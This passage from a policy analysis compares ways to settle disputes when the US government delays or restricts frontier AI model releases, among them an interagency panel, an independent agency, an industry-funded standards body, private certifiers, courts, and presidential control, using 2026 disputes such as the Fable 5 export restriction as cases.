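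Waiting a few more months for a document that has been secret for 30 years usually does the requester no great harm, but a developer whose model had to stay offline during an appeal could lose most of the benefit of winning. ISCAP also refuses appeals about information that is already the subject of a federal lawsuit. Under the same rule, Anthropic would have had to choose between a panel and the courts in its dispute with the Pentagon.

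No single procedure would suit all three disputes of 2026. An appeal like ISCAP's would best suit a dispute over whether an AI model may stay on sale, because a panel could test the agency's finding against evidence. Deciding who gets early access is closer to export licensing, in which BIS already considers the reliability of each party to a transaction. The Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Claude has no close counterpart, because none of the four bodies decides what terms a supplier may put in a government contract. A panel that took on that question would first need a standard for answering it.

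## The case for an interagency panel

Proposals to put several agencies in charge of frontier AI predate the disputes of 2026. In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*. They wanted developers to get a license before releasing the most advanced models, and offered Congress four possible overseers: a new interagency body modeled on CFIUS, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, or a new agency. In December they and Senator Maggie Hassan turned the framework into a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which gave the oversight role to an office in Commerce. The head of that office would have coordinated with eight named agencies but made the decisions alone, and a developer could have appealed only to the Secretary of Commerce. The policy archive AGORA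 lists the bill as defunct.

The interagency option remained under discussion. ControlAI, an advocacy group, lists a "CFIUS-like coordinating body" as one possible form of an AI regulator. According to the James Madison Institute, a think tank critical of the idea, the New York Times reported in May 2026 that the White House was considering an interagency review of models before release.

All of these bodies would review or license models, not hear developers' complaints against agencies. The arguments for a panel to hear such complaints come mostly from people who were defending existing bodies or asking for fairer procedures in general.

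### Expertise, competing missions and secret evidence

Supporters can point out that no single agency has everything it needs to judge a frontier model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know most about testing models often lack the power to act on what they find. In the United States, the relevant knowledge is spread across CAISI, the NSA, CISA, Energy, the Treasury, State and several White House offices.

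The June talks over Fable 5 illustrate the value of combining agencies' expertise. Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), but CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate and the company made more. Members of an interagency panel answer to their own departments and can vote against the chair's department. Congress could instead gather the specialists in one office, and the 2024 bill required other agencies to lend staff to Commerce for at least a year, but borrowed employees work for the head of the office and cannot outvote that person.

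This matters because the departments want different things. In the Bass, Berry & Sims article, Mi-Yong Kim likens the Operating Committee's chair to a neutral judge and argues that the export committees give each agency's views equal weight so that none can dominate. On a frontier model, Defense would raise its usual concerns about enemies and Commerce its usual concerns about lost sales. The Treasury would worry about attacks on banks, and State would hear from allies who wanted access. These officials are not impartial, but their differing interests give each a reason to question the others' evidence.

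However, Kim's neutral judge needs rules to apply. When the government tightened controls on exports to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 and 2020, the new rules did not make clear what officials should approve or deny. Kim says the committees then faced a "massive number" of disputes whose outcomes were very difficult to predict. The law on frontier AI is even less settled. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls Lutnick's June order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". Without a standard, a panel would probably produce results as unpredictable as those in the Huawei cases, so its supporters have to propose a standard as well.

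Some of the evidence in these disputes is also secret, such as intelligence about attackers or the details of a working exploit. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that Lutnick's letter was based on an evaluation of the model's risks and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm, and pointed to CAISI when asked whether BIS had done its own analysis. The lawmakers could learn little more in a public hearing. Panel members with security clearances could ask for CAISI's test results in a closed session and check whether the tests came before or after the letter.

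A President could also create a panel quickly by executive order, as Clinton did with the Operating Committee, ACEP and ISCAP. Under the 2024 bill, Congress would first have had to pass the law, and Commerce would then have had 180 days to open its office and a year to write the regulations. But the next President could abolish a panel created by executive order just as quickly. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that a durable solution must bind future administrations too, which requires legislation. An executive order could still be a start, as it was for CFIUS.

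### The analogy with vulnerability disclosure

Cybersecurity offers some evidence that people with conflicting interests will accept a common procedure. In a paper for Aspen Digital, four Comcast employees compare access to frontier models with coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair. Before this practice became common, researchers sometimes published flaws immediately, companies sometimes denied that the flaws existed, and users suffered as a result. From the late 1980s, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University helped establish common norms, which later became international standards. Researchers who acted in good faith also gained legal protection. The Comcast employees argue that predictable rules sped up security work because discoveries led to repairs instead of panic.

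They want similar rules for early access to powerful models. An organization's eligibility would depend mainly on how much harm its disruption could cause. Organizations with access would have to handle the model securely and share what they learned. Access would widen in stages so that defenders could keep up with the flaws they found.

The criticism was aimed at AI developers, who at the time chose the early users themselves. By mid-July the administration was making that choice, according to two people cited in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), although a White House official said the administration does not approve private companies' releases. The criticism applies equally to officials, because a hospital left off an unpublished list cannot tell whether someone considered it a risk or nobody thought of it.

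Comcast runs communications networks and would benefit from early access, so its employees are not neutral about who should qualify. Vulnerability disclosure also grew largely through voluntary coordination, without a tribunal to rule on disputes. The analogy is therefore a stronger argument for published rules than for a panel to enforce them.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) had already applied the same history to AI. It proposed a coordinator inside the government to receive reports of dangerous capabilities from developers and other finders. The coordinator would pass the important reports to "defender" agencies, organized in working groups with named leaders, so that they could prepare before the public learned of the capabilities. In one example, a developer discovers before release that a model is good at cyberattacks, and the government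 and AI developers use that ability to protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic did something similar in 2026 when it gave Mythos first to 12 companies so that they could repair their own software.

The proposal relied partly on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required developers to notify the government of very large training runs, as *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* recounts. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but parts of the idea have since returned. In July 2026 the White House and private companies launched a clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities, and the new task force is to build its own system for reporting jailbreaks.

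A working system of this kind might have changed how the Fable dispute began. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call scheduled to discuss something else, and that they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary. A coordinator could have sent Jassy's report to specialists first. But O'Brien and colleagues designed their system to share information, not to decide whether a developer may release a model.

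### De Mooy's tests for a fair procedure

The clearest account of what a developer should be able to demand comes from Michelle De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that the government may reasonably review powerful models before release. The issue, in De Mooy's view, is whether officials follow a procedure or simply use their discretion, and five questions would show which:

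- What makes a model subject to review? The government should publish the relevant kinds of capability and the standard of evidence, so that a developer can predict the answer before training ends. Export rules have long stated the strength of encryption they cover while officials kept their testing methods secret.
- How long can a review last? There should be a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its basis.
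- Who gets early access, and why? In August about 100 organizations had it, under criteria that nobody outside could see.
- What can a developer do about a mistaken decision? It should receive a written explanation of the evidence, the reasoning and the standard, with only narrow redactions for security. It should also learn how to get the restriction lifted, and be able to appeal to another government authority.
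- What will the public learn? At a minimum, the government should publish yearly statistics and announce promptly when a review leads to a restriction.

More than two months later, the government had still not published its review framework, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, so outsiders could not check it against any of these tests. De Mooy does not propose an interagency panel. The "other authority" could be a judge or an independent regulator, and a panel would qualify only if the agency that made the original decision did not control it.

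### A model panel

A proposal has to be specific before anyone can test it against the records of existing bodies. The version below takes its rules mainly from those bodies and from De Mooy.

| Feature | Rule |
|---|---|
| Disputes | Orders or requests that delay, restrict or withdraw a frontier model, and decisions about early access |
| Members | One senior official each from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury; at least four must vote |
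| Chair | A career official from outside those departments, with a fixed term and no vote |
| Who may file | The developer, or a member department that disagrees with another |
| Burden of proof | On the department that wants the restriction |
| Possible orders | Release, release with conditions, limited access, or one delay of up to 14 days to obtain specified evidence |
| Time limit | 14 days for a model already on sale, 30 days for one not yet released |
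| If time runs out | The restriction ends |
| Reasons | In writing to both sides, with narrow redactions, and a public summary |
| Appeal | Either side may petition the President, who must give written reasons for overruling the panel |

The panel covers requests as well as orders because OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 without receiving an order. If it covered only formal orders, an agency could avoid a hearing by making a request instead. The panel does not cover disputes like the Pentagon's over contract terms, because nobody has written a standard for deciding them.

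A department that imposed or requested the restriction argues its case but does not vote. In June this rule would have barred Commerce from voting, and perhaps Defense too, because the NSA, which is part of Defense, was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. The panel decides by majority, and a tie ends the restriction because the department has failed to prove its case. The NSA, CISA and CAISSI (formerly CAISI) supply technical evidence but do not vote. The chair's staff prepares the file, much as the archivists do for ISCAP.

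To win, the department must show that the model would more likely than not add significantly to the risk of serious harm, and that no milder order would be enough. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from a group that advocates AI regulation, would have courts uphold emergency orders on "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm. In American law, that phrase usually means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if another reasonable person would not. That standard suits a judge reviewing someone else's decision, but a panel hearing the facts for the first time should decide which side is probably right.

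The outcome also depends on what the panel compares the model with. The 2024 bill would have measured added risk against what a person could do without access to any covered frontier model. Under that test, Anthropic's argument that rival models could find the same flaws would have mattered little if those rivals were covered too. The model panel compares a model with everything already available to the public, including rival models, because restricting one product does little good if attackers can switch to another. But each release then makes the next one easier to justify, so a series of small increases in danger could pass without any of them looking significant.

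In an emergency, a department can restrict a model immediately, but the restriction lapses after 72 hours unless the department files its evidence with the panel. This rule adapts ARI's plan, which gives the government the same 72 hours to go to court. After Lutnick's letter of June 12, Commerce would have had to file by June 15 and the panel would have had to decide by June 29, a day before Commerce lifted the controls. If the panel had also ordered a delay, the dispute could have lasted until mid-July. Anthropic might have gained no time, but it would have received a ruling on whether the restriction was justified.

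The model panel could not order an indefinite ban. De Mooy would let a review end in a continued restriction if officials identify the law that permits it, but the model panel would require a department to obtain such a restriction through another law, outside the panel's procedure.

### Consultation among agencies in June 2026

One objection is that many agencies took part in the Fable dispute, and Anthropic still had no fair hearing. The National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury's chief information officer and the NSA all joined the technical talks, according to Axios, and one source described far more agencies and meetings than a single technical issue would normally involve. If the departments' different missions were going to protect the company, they would have done so then.

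The agencies joined only after the restriction was in place. Kessler told the House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. BIS can impose a license requirement by writing to a single company, without the sign-off from State, Defense and Energy that a license application would need. Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic got 90 minutes' warning, and its argument about rival models did not persuade the officials.

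The later talks were consultation rather than adjudication, because they concerned what Anthropic had to change and no official had to prove that the original restriction was necessary. The heads of the agencies approved the changes gradually, which may have given each of them something close to a veto. Under the model panel, they would have voted once, by a deadline, and explained in writing why they accepted or rejected the comparison with other models. The law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* that the letter ending the controls set no criteria for imposing them again and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

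This reply is less convincing when the President has already taken a side. Axios reports that Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive at President Trump's direction. Every voting member of the model panel would work for the President, who could also overrule them. He could probably still get the result he wanted, though he would have to put his reasons in writing if the panel had found against him.

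## The cases for a different arbiter

Every official with a vote on the model panel would work for the President, so many critics of the June shutdown want someone else to judge these disputes. Their candidates include a new agency, a standards body funded by AI companies, private certifiers and the federal courts. OpenAI would leave the final decision about a release to the developer, while some officials want stricter government control. Others think nobody should have the power to delay a release.

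### An independent agency

Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of AI models and to give it a narrow emergency power. Each would be of little use without the other. Officials would still turn to laws written for other purposes, as they did in June, if the agency had no power of its own. If they had the power but no trusted evaluator, they could restrict models based on claims that nobody had checked.

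The agency would normally take 30 days to review a model before release. Outside experts would check its results, and it would have to put its findings in writing. If someone reported an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to examine the claim. It could then issue a temporary order, but would have to get independent validation and issue a written decision within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof throughout, so an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. A developer could challenge the result in court.

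Rasser also wants the response to match the problem:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| A moderate increase in the harm a user could do | Release on conditions, with narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk capability with safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required repairs |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, a classified review and referral to other agencies |

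If Anthropic's account of the Amazon jailbreak is right, the jailbreak belonged in the top row. Anthropic would still have had to supply a new classifier, but customers could have kept using Fable 5 in the meantime.

Rasser argues that 72 hours could be enough for a serious review, even though developers test their own models for months, because the agency would only have to check one specific claim and would already have results from its review before release. CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations and has testing agreements with five developers. Rasser's argument works well for a case like the Amazon jailbreak, where testers can run the same prompts again. It is weaker when the warning comes from intelligence about an attacker's plans or concerns an ability that nobody thought to test.

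The 30-day review would delay some releases, though Rasser expects most of it to overlap with testing that companies already do. A company can also plan for a scheduled review, whereas the June shutdown cut off customers without warning. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued, told the court that losing access was eroding its viability.

The plan's most obvious weakness is that Congress would have to pass and fund it. CAISI, which would supply the technical staff, has about 30 employees and received about $30 million in total since 2024. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped center would need about $84 million a year.

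The agency would also rule on its own restrictions, since it would test the AI model, issue the order and write the decision justifying it. Outside validators would make it harder for the agency to ignore the evidence, but a developer would have to go to court to get a decision from anyone else. The model panel separates these roles better, because the department that wants a restriction cannot vote on it.

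*Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, proposes mandatory vetting of every frontier model before release. A model that failed could not go on sale. This rule would itself be a veto, although Sexton says the aim is not to give the government a standing veto, which it already has in practice. It would improve on the current veto by requiring officials to test a model before blocking it.

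Sexton suggests CAISI as one possible vetter, with a budget of at least $100 million a year. It already tests models, it belongs to the same department as BIS, and it could get classified information more easily than a private firm. Sexton admits that government agencies can take years to decide, while AI companies release new models every few months. A future administration could also use the vetting power for purposes other than safety.

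CAISI's place in the Commerce Department is a serious problem for a developer contesting an order from the Secretary of Commerce, because the Secretary can dismiss the center's leaders at will. A larger budget would improve the center's tests but would not make it independent of the Secretary.

Sexton's other option is private auditors called independent verification organizations. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would have the government license them. According to the law firm DLA Piper in *US Federal*, under an earlier draft the auditors would have examined each developer twice a year and whenever CAISI's director asked. Under the July bill, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model.

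The auditors would therefore provide evidence, and the Secretary would still decide. Sexton also notes that the bill does not require anyone to judge, before a model's launch, whether to block it. And because developers would pay the auditors, the auditors in a badly designed system could approve whatever the developers wanted to release.

### An industry-funded body under federal supervision

On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization that oversees American brokerage firms. The firms pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

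Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved effective. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, says a board of independent technical experts would review the models. The watchdog would develop its tests with government agencies and national laboratories.

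The main attraction is that AI companies can pay for skilled staff and computing power that Congress has been slow to fund. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have also all praised the idea, although Altman and Musk rarely agree. Their support makes cooperation more likely, but it also suggests that none of them expects the body to be very strict with their companies.

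Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and in July the President's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. Claims Journal reports that it was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies frustrated by the administration's inconsistency. The funding, the tests and the SEC's exact role were undecided. In the autumn the White House instead announced the voluntary accord, under which each company hires its own auditor.

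Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, consider the FINRA model reasonable but say that it leaves five problems unsolved:

- **Independence.** Companies would be paying for their own evaluation. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the crisis badly damaged public trust in that arrangement. FINRA's rules require public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but public members can have conflicts of interest too.
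- **National security.** An inspection of a brokerage firm does not uncover military secrets, but a test of a frontier model might. The body would also have early access to every leading model, which would make it a major target for spies.
- **Legitimacy.** Allied governments may not trust standards from an American body that American companies pay for. The public may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy.
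- **Access and talent.** Companies currently decide what evaluators may see, one release at a time, and most people who can do the testing work for those companies.
- **Measurement.** Nobody has a settled method for measuring how dangerous a frontier model is, and models may change after a test.

Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work to deal with the conflict of interest. Funders outside the industry would pay for the safety standards, AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. A small group with security clearances would use intelligence to improve the tests, but the government would not write them. The public would see ratings, the developer would get confidential findings, and details of dangerous capabilities would stay classified.

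Hassabis's plan deals better with testing than with disputes. In finance, a broker who loses a disciplinary case at FINRA can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. A similar route would let an AI developer appeal to someone other than the tester, but neither article describes one in the plan. The body's decisions would also need legal protection. Otherwise a developer could pass every test and still receive a letter from Commerce, much as Anthropic did.

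### Private certifiers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would go further and let several private bodies compete. The government would authorize and oversee them. A developer could choose to join one, which would certify the developer if it met a heightened standard of care. The law would then protect the developer from certain lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to commit fraud, for example, the victims could not win damages from the developer for that misuse.

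Ball argues for this system largely by arguing against a central regulator. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and many others, and a single regulator would give them one place to lobby. They might seek a rule requiring a licensed professional to check an AI model's work, even where the check did little for safety. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle these conflicts openly, and that a supposedly technical agency would let them avoid doing so.

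Ball also doubts that the government would pay for a good regulator. Controls on advanced chips have often had bipartisan support, yet BIS, which enforces them, has outdated computer systems and too little money. A private body could raise money elsewhere and adopt new technology faster. Developers might also share sensitive information with it more willingly, since they would worry less about a regulator using the information against them.

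Certifiers could attract customers by setting looser requirements. Ball proposes safeguards against this, and admits that competition is an imperfect solution to the problems of regulation. The government could withdraw a lenient certifier's authority, but it would need enough expertise to notice the leniency, which is part of the problem private governance was supposed to avoid.

The bargain also protects developers against lawsuits over misuse, whereas in the 2026 conflicts Anthropic needed protection against a government department. A certificate might have been useful evidence in June, but Commerce could have ignored it. Ball wrote the paper more than a year before the Fable dispute. He has since joined OpenAI to build a frontier AI policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

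### Courts and Congress

Federal judges have life tenure and do not work for the President or the AI companies, so courts appeal to those who think both the administration and the industry have too much at stake. The Center for American Progress accepts that a President may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it wants Congress to limit this power to temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override the President.

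These limits would apply whatever law the President relied on, so an agency that faced strict rules under a new AI law could not avoid them by using export controls instead. The congressional override is less promising. Congress would normally have to pass a law to reverse a restriction, and the President could veto it. Even without a veto, Congress would have had to act unusually fast to vote before the 18 days of controls on Fable ended.

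Anthropic has suggested several ways to involve the courts. Its June policy framework (Anthropic, 2026) offered lawmakers a choice of powers for a government agency, from fines to restrictions on models already in use. One possible safeguard would require the agency to sue for any remedy it wanted. In an emergency, the agency could restrict a model first, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another safeguard would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and never on its own assessment of the risk.

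A more detailed version became public on October 16, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. It would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

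Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or outside evaluators. The judge would assess the evidence independently, rather than only asking whether the officials' view was reasonable. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause to the developer, its users and the public.

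Commerce would probably have lost the Fable case under this test, based on the evidence now public. It would have had to connect an imminent disaster to one jailbreak, which revealed flaws that other models could also find. Anthropic would have had a public ruling, and its service would not have been interrupted.

Safety advocates thought the bill would protect developers too much. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the judge would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. The high threshold partly addresses this objection, since Commerce would have to prove a catastrophic risk to win. But a judge who was unsure whether a disaster was imminent would still be instructed to weigh only the harm of blocking the model. Independent evaluators could also certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute,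 predicted that they would compete to sell the easiest audit at the lowest price.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the court route. He said that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, and that courts could act quickly in an emergency, as they do with urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that ordinary workplace dangers are a poor comparison, because a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible. Even in workplace cases, a court can issue a temporary order before the employer is notified. Mowshowitz wants the government to restrict a dangerous model first and the developer to have a quick way to challenge the restriction in court afterwards.

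This is close to the emergency option in Anthropic's June framework. The disagreement is mainly about who should bear the harm from a mistake while the court is deciding. Keeping a model available puts the public at risk if the government was right, while taking it offline hurts the developer and its customers even if the government was wrong.

It is also unclear whether the bill would have prevented another order like the one in June. Stanciuc reports that it would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model. Yet Cimino said it would not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. If those powers survived, Commerce could write another letter, which would be much easier than proving its case to a judge.

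A court also depends on the evidence that the parties bring to it. Mowshowitz points out that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed closer inspection in his November essay, whose principles for legislation include evaluators who work inside AI companies with access like an employee's (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

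### Mandatory tests without a power to block

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, would leave the release decision to the developer. The most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a model. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

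This arrangement would let CAISI's testers report bad news without also having to decide whether to shut down a product with millions of users, so companies and politicians would have less reason to pressure them. The public would learn when a company had ignored a warning. Companies would also remain legally responsible for severe harm, which should make them cautious.

Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary with the same title as the blueprint, that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. A center with too few staff would miss deadlines, and models would go on sale without a completed evaluation. The blueprint also does not define "severe risk", although several of its requirements depend on the term. It relies on legal liability for harm to help enforce the system but does not say what a victim would have to prove.

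The plan does not need an arbiter as long as the government accepts the developer's decision. But if officials believe a release is dangerous, they may still turn to export controls or an informal request. Little more than three weeks after OpenAI published the blueprint, such a request delayed GPT-5.6.

### Control by the President and the security agencies

Some officials think the security agencies should have more control over frontier models. Before Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was pushing for stricter controls on models like Mythos, while Wiles favored a voluntary preview, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. The public record covers officials' positions more fully than their reasons, but there is a serious case for control by the security agencies.

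One argument for letting the security agencies decide is that they know things developers don't. A developer can measure how well its model finds software flaws, but it may not know that a foreign intelligence service is preparing to attack a particular system with the same technique. Even OpenAI's blueprint says that no private company can match the government's classified intelligence, its expertise in cyber and biological defense, or its secure computers. Sharing this information with a large panel or a court would increase the risk of a leak, and the most sensitive evidence might be the hardest to share.

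Another argument for presidential control is that the President is responsible for defense. If attackers used an AI model to shut down hospitals, the public would expect the President to answer for it. A judge or an assistant secretary on a panel would face much less blame. Supporters can argue that the person responsible for preventing an attack should not have to wait for the agreement of people who are not. Voters can also remove a President, unlike the board of an industry-funded regulator.

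Speed may be the most persuasive reason for a different arbiter. Rasser, who criticizes the June order, says the restriction came only 24 hours after the jailbreak was reported. If the threat had been as bad as officials feared, a two-week hearing would have given attackers two weeks to use the model. Officials who can act on incomplete evidence will sometimes be wrong, but waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

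These reasons justify a power to act first better than a power to decide the whole dispute. A few judges or panel members with security clearances could see the secret evidence, and a short emergency restriction could give them time to study it. The President's responsibility for defense does not make the President's officials better at judging whether their own decision was a mistake.

Developers also need to know how to avoid a restriction. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the June arrangements an involuntary licensing system and argues that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. Officials may withhold some of their evidence because the intelligence is secret, but that does not excuse the lack of a standard.

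The Center for American Progress also worries about deliberate abuse. It imagines a President who gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuses the other party. A President might also delay one company's model while approving a competitor's, perhaps a company the President's family had invested in. These examples are hypothetical, but under the current secrecy outsiders would struggle to find out if they happened.

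### No gate

*Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), written for the James Madison Institute, argues that no one should have the power to hold up a release, because officials might misuse it. A developer whose revenue depends on government approval will give up a great deal to get it. One administration might ask for safeguards against cyberattacks, and a later one might ask why a model disagrees with federal policy.

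Loesel's main example is China. In 2022 the Chinese government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms. In 2023 it added security assessments for AI services open to the public. Regulators then began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's political content, including its agreement with "core socialist values". Registration had become a license, which let the government decide what AI products people used and what those products could tell them.

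The Chinese example shows how easily a review can expand, but China already censored its press and internet before it regulated AI. American courts could stop some demands about political content if the demands became known and a developer was willing to sue. The Center for American Progress disagrees with Loesel about whether frontier AI needs new law, but it also fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release. Informal requests are especially easy to abuse in this way because they leave no order for a court to review.

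Loesel prefers the voluntary testing that CAISI already does. Developers would share significantly more capable models a few weeks before release, and the government would use that time to prepare for threats. Supporters of this approach can also point to foreign competition. When the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong new model in July, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, complained that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of AI models.

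The events of June showed a problem with the argument Loesel made in May. Even without a new approval requirement, the government keeps older powers such as export controls. To get what Loesel wants, Congress would have to limit those powers too, and then the government might have no quick way to stop a model that really was dangerous.

### Points of fact in dispute

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much risk the public should accept in return for faster progress. Many others are about how institutions behave, and the records of the export committees, CFIUS, the VEP and ISCAP offer evidence on five of them:

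- **Openness.** Rasser and the Center for American Progress believe that the government can disclose enough about a restriction for others to check it. Supporters of control by the security agencies expect the most important evidence to stay secret. The question is how much existing bodies actually tell applicants and the public.
- **Delay.** Rasser expects an agency to examine an urgent claim in 72 hours, while Sexton warns that government reviews can take years. It matters whether existing bodies meet their deadlines, and what happens to an applicant when they do not.
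- **Capture.** Nguyen and colleagues worry about regulated companies, Ball about every industry that AI threatens, and Rasser about executives who can telephone a cabinet secretary. Each fear predicts that a different group will have steady influence over decisions.
- **Bias.** Supporters of a panel expect departments with different missions to balance one another. Their opponents could reply that the other departments will usually give way when a security agency warns of danger. Votes, appeals and outcomes could show which happens more often.
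- **Enforceability.** Every plan that limits the government assumes that officials will obey an unwelcome decision. They may instead be able to use another law, make an informal request or ask the President to overrule it.

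## What applicants and the public are told

The four existing bodies must decide in every case how much to disclose, and the amount depends heavily on whether they are telling the company involved, Congress or the public.

### The company in the case

A company that applies for an export license learns the result but little about how officials reached it. Mi-Yong Kim, the former Operating Committee chair, explains in the Bass, Berry & Sims article that the company does not hear which concerns each agency raised or see the extra information the agencies submitted during their discussions. The committees treated some disputed cases involving Huawei and similar companies as precedents and others as one-offs. Kim defends the committees on almost every other point, but she says the closed process does not help companies work out which sales to pursue, even when they have dealt with the same buyer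 before. She compares predicting the agencies' positions to reading tea leaves.

The licensing rules require BIS to tell a company somewhat more when it intends to refuse an application. BIS must give the legal basis for the refusal, any changes that might make the sale acceptable, and, as far as national security and foreign policy allow, the specific considerations behind the decision. That qualification gives officials broad discretion over what to disclose, which may explain why, by Kim's account, applicants receive so little detail. Even so, a refused applicant has a better claim to an explanation than Anthropic had in June, when Commerce imposed a license requirement before the company had applied for anything.

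A company under CFIUS review learns more than the public because it answers the committee's questions and negotiates any conditions. It can often guess what worries the agencies from what they ask it to change. It does not normally see the committee's risk analysis, although a 2014 court ruling in favor of the company Ralls gives parties a right to see the unclassified evidence before the President blocks a deal.

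Under the VEP, a software maker learns about a flaw only if the government decides to disclose it. ISCAP tells appellants its decision and gives them any text it has released, with codes showing the legal ground for each remaining redaction. Readers can tell from the codes what type of secret is being protected, such as an intelligence source, but not why the panel found the agency's argument convincing.

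### Congress

CFIUS gives Congress the most information about individual cases. When it finishes a case, it must by law send congressional leaders and the relevant committees a notice describing what it did and the factors that decided the case. Those members can also ask for a briefing afterward, classified if necessary, so lawmakers can learn a company's secrets without those secrets becoming public.

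Congress wanted similar detail about export licenses. In 2023 the House Foreign Affairs Committee reported that BIS approved most requests to send controlled technology to Chinese companies, even those on the Entity List. President Trump signed a law in August 2025 that requires BIS to report certain applications to Congress every year, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer*. For each application, BIS must name the applicant and the recipient, describe the item, and give the value of the sale and whether it approved the application. The law covers only recipients that are in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and on the Entity List or a list of military end users. The first report was due in August 2026.

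The required entries do not include the agencies' reasons or votes. Lawmakers can see that BIS approved a sale to a listed Chinese company but not whether Defense objected to it. The law also exempts the report from public release. Trade lawyer Luciano Racco told Export Compliance Daily that he still expects the report to affect behavior, because companies may avoid applications that could lead to a congressional investigation and BIS may take longer over the ones it has to report. He also warned that a leak could damage a company's reputation before any court could help. An AI developer would have similar worries if Congress received a list of every model that officials had thought too dangerous to release.

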